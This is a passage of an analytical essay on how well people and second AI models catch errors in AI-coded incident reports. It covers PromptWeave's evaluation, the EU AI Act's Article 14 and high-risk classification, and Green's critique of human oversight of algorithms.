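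It caught between 58% and 84% of the invalid codes, depending on the category. The published rates imply that it caught about 67 of 88 invalid codes overall and wrongly rejected about 12 of 152 valid ones. If a second model did equally well in the 1,000-report example, it would leave 19 wrong codes instead of 48, but it would also remove 16 correct ones. The total would be 203, which is almost exactly right, so a team that checked only its totals would not notice that 35 reports were coded wrongly.

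These rates may be too favourable, because the researchers appear to have used the same audited emails to help write the review prompt and to measure its performance. Liu and Gao encountered this problem when they tried to stop models from trusting false notes about computer code. Their most promising prompt wording raised accuracy by 18 points on the original examples but by only about 8 on new ones, where the gain was not significant. An incident team should therefore test a reviewing model on reports that were not used to write its prompt.

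Liu and Gao also measured how well one model checked individual claims when it had no other task. It rejected 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. It wrongly rejected only 2% of true assurances, but 45% of true warnings. If a model treated incident codes the same way, it could dismiss a supervisory failure that an analyst had correctly recorded. It is safer to let such a model raise objections than to let it delete codes.

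Another limit of Dunivin and colleagues' second step is that it cannot find missing codes, because it examines only the codes that the first step assigned. They recommend checking a sample of texts without a given code and, if many need it, running a similar review on those texts.

A review by a second model, or by the same model again, can reduce errors without making the final judgement any more the expert's own. If an analyst accepts the review's result as readily as she accepted the first suggestion, the record still depends on model output. A team could run the review after she has saved her final code and have a colleague check any disagreement against the evidence.

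### PromptWeave's target for revisions

*Prototype of a Generative AI-Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis* (Fujiwara, Banno and Okada, 2026) describes PromptWeave, a set of prompts for using AI to stimulate analysts' thinking rather than automate their work. The prompts have ChatGPT-5.2 analyse an accident in three phases, starting with people and their tasks, then systems and rules, and then the organisation. They forbid terms such as "carelessness" and "lack of attention", so that the model has to describe the conditions behind an error. To encourage active engagement, Fujiwara and colleagues set a target for analysts to revise, add to or reject 30% to 60% of the output.

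In the 1,000-report example, a reviewer who caught all 80 errors and changed nothing else would override 29% of the suggestions, narrowly missing the 30% target. With the better tool, which made 20 errors in 220 suggestions, she would have to reject 46 correct codes to reach it. The comparison is only rough because PromptWeave's measure covers whole analyses and counts additions, but any fixed target for changes has this problem. Green similarly objects to official guidance that counts human oversight as meaningful only if people regularly disagree with the algorithm. Green argues that if a tool needs that many corrections, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

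The evaluation of PromptWeave covered 121 Japanese industrial accidents. For each one, ChatGPT-5.2 produced one analysis with PromptWeave and another with a single ordinary prompt. Six safety practitioners then scored all the analyses on eight measures. On six of these measures, PromptWeave's published average was the highest possible score, so every practitioner must have given it the maximum for every accident, 4,356 times in total.

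Scores that never vary cannot show where a method works well or badly. Some of the measures also reward features that the model was explicitly told to include. PromptWeave instructs the model to explain each factor in four parts and to consider ten categories of factors, and the practitioners scored whether the analyses had four layers and covered the ten categories evenly. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that many scores were close to the upper limit and that the raters' expectations may have influenced the scores. They also warn that the strong guidance in the prompts could lock analysts into one way of thinking.

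Analysts revised a median of 43% of the output from PromptWeave, which was within the target range, and 68% of the output from the ordinary prompt. PromptWeave's output may have needed fewer changes, or analysts may have checked it less closely because it was polished. The study included no planted errors that could have distinguished between these explanations.

Fujiwara and colleagues interpret their results as changes in how analysts think, but the practitioners mostly scored the quality of the model's output. The paper does not describe a test in which analysts worked on comparable cases with and without PromptWeave, so it does not show that they reasoned better with it. To test that, analysts would have to investigate new accidents on their own before and after a period of using PromptWeave, and independent experts would have to score their work.

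### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act explicitly calls automation bias. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, with some exceptions.

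Article 14 does not set a minimum error-detection rate or prescribe any of the audits described above. Reviewers could still miss 48 of 80 errors even if the provider warned about automation bias in the manual and supplied an override button. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see difficulties in legally enforcing the awareness requirement and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For an incident team, the context includes the backlog and the time allowed per report, which the tool's provider does not control. Awareness alone seems unlikely to be enough, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial did worse with flawed recommendations despite 20 hours of training.

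The duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm White & Case reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to these dates.

### Whether incident-analysis tools are high-risk

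Most tools that only code past incidents probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III does not list incident analysis, although it does include safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples that suggest a narrow reading of that category. In these examples, tools that manage trouble tickets for digital infrastructure or analyse anomalies in power-grid data to improve future operations are not high-risk, but a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down parts of a grid is. The same software could therefore be exempt when used to explain a past outage but covered when operators use it during one.

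The answer may also change if an employer uses the codes to judge its staff. The European Commission's *Employment* page mentions AI systems that affect decisions about work-related relationships as potentially high-risk. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final one. If a hangar's managers used the code "routine violation" to decide whether to discipline the mechanic, the coding tool could count as high-risk.

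The provider could then try to rely on an exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a tool for an Annex III use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The law firm Freshfields gives classifying documents as an example of a procedural task. But assigning the code "routine violation" involves judging someone's conduct, so it is hard to call purely procedural. Another exception covers tools that improve the result of a completed human activity, which might apply to a tool that checks an analyst's codes after she has finished.

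None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Combining incident codes into a record of each mechanic's reliability could well count as profiling. The examples come from draft guidelines, so the boundaries may change in the final version. The European Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

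### Green's criticism and the best reply

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which people mostly cannot do. Seven of the policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. According to Green, officials in high-stakes settings can usually disagree already, but often do so in harmful ways. He also notes that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that people tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Checking can also be harder than the original task, because organisations adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than people do, and then ask people to judge its predictions.

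Green's second criticism is that human oversight makes a poor system look safe and shifts the blame to the person reviewing it. After a false facial-recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the 1,000-report example, the analysts would have signed the 48 wrong records, although other people had chosen the tool and set the deadlines.

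The best reply is that the evidence shows human oversight to be unreliable rather than impossible. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors. Green also accepts that research may improve human oversight, but calls the extent of that improvement an open empirical question. People accepted wrong advice less often under the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Even reviewers who catch only 40% of errors remove 32 false codes that would remain without review.

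Incident analysts may also have an advantage over a judge who sees a risk score. The judge cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend, whereas the analyst can call the mechanic or pull the task cards. If her employer doesn't give her the time or access to do so, Green's criticism applies to her almost unchanged.

Green's alternative, which does not call for removing people from these decisions, would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing. The agency would have to give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A hospital or airline would need a different approval process but could meet the same standard of evidence. Before relying on its analysts' signatures, it could compare their work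 with and without the tool and measure what share of errors they catch.

Evidence that the final judgement is the analyst's own cannot require that suggestions never influence her. Green criticises a Wisconsin court that allowed a risk score in sentencing partly on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. A score that can never change a decision has no use. A coding tool is likewise useful only if it sometimes leads an analyst to a different code, and that code is still her own judgement if she changed it because of evidence she checked herself.
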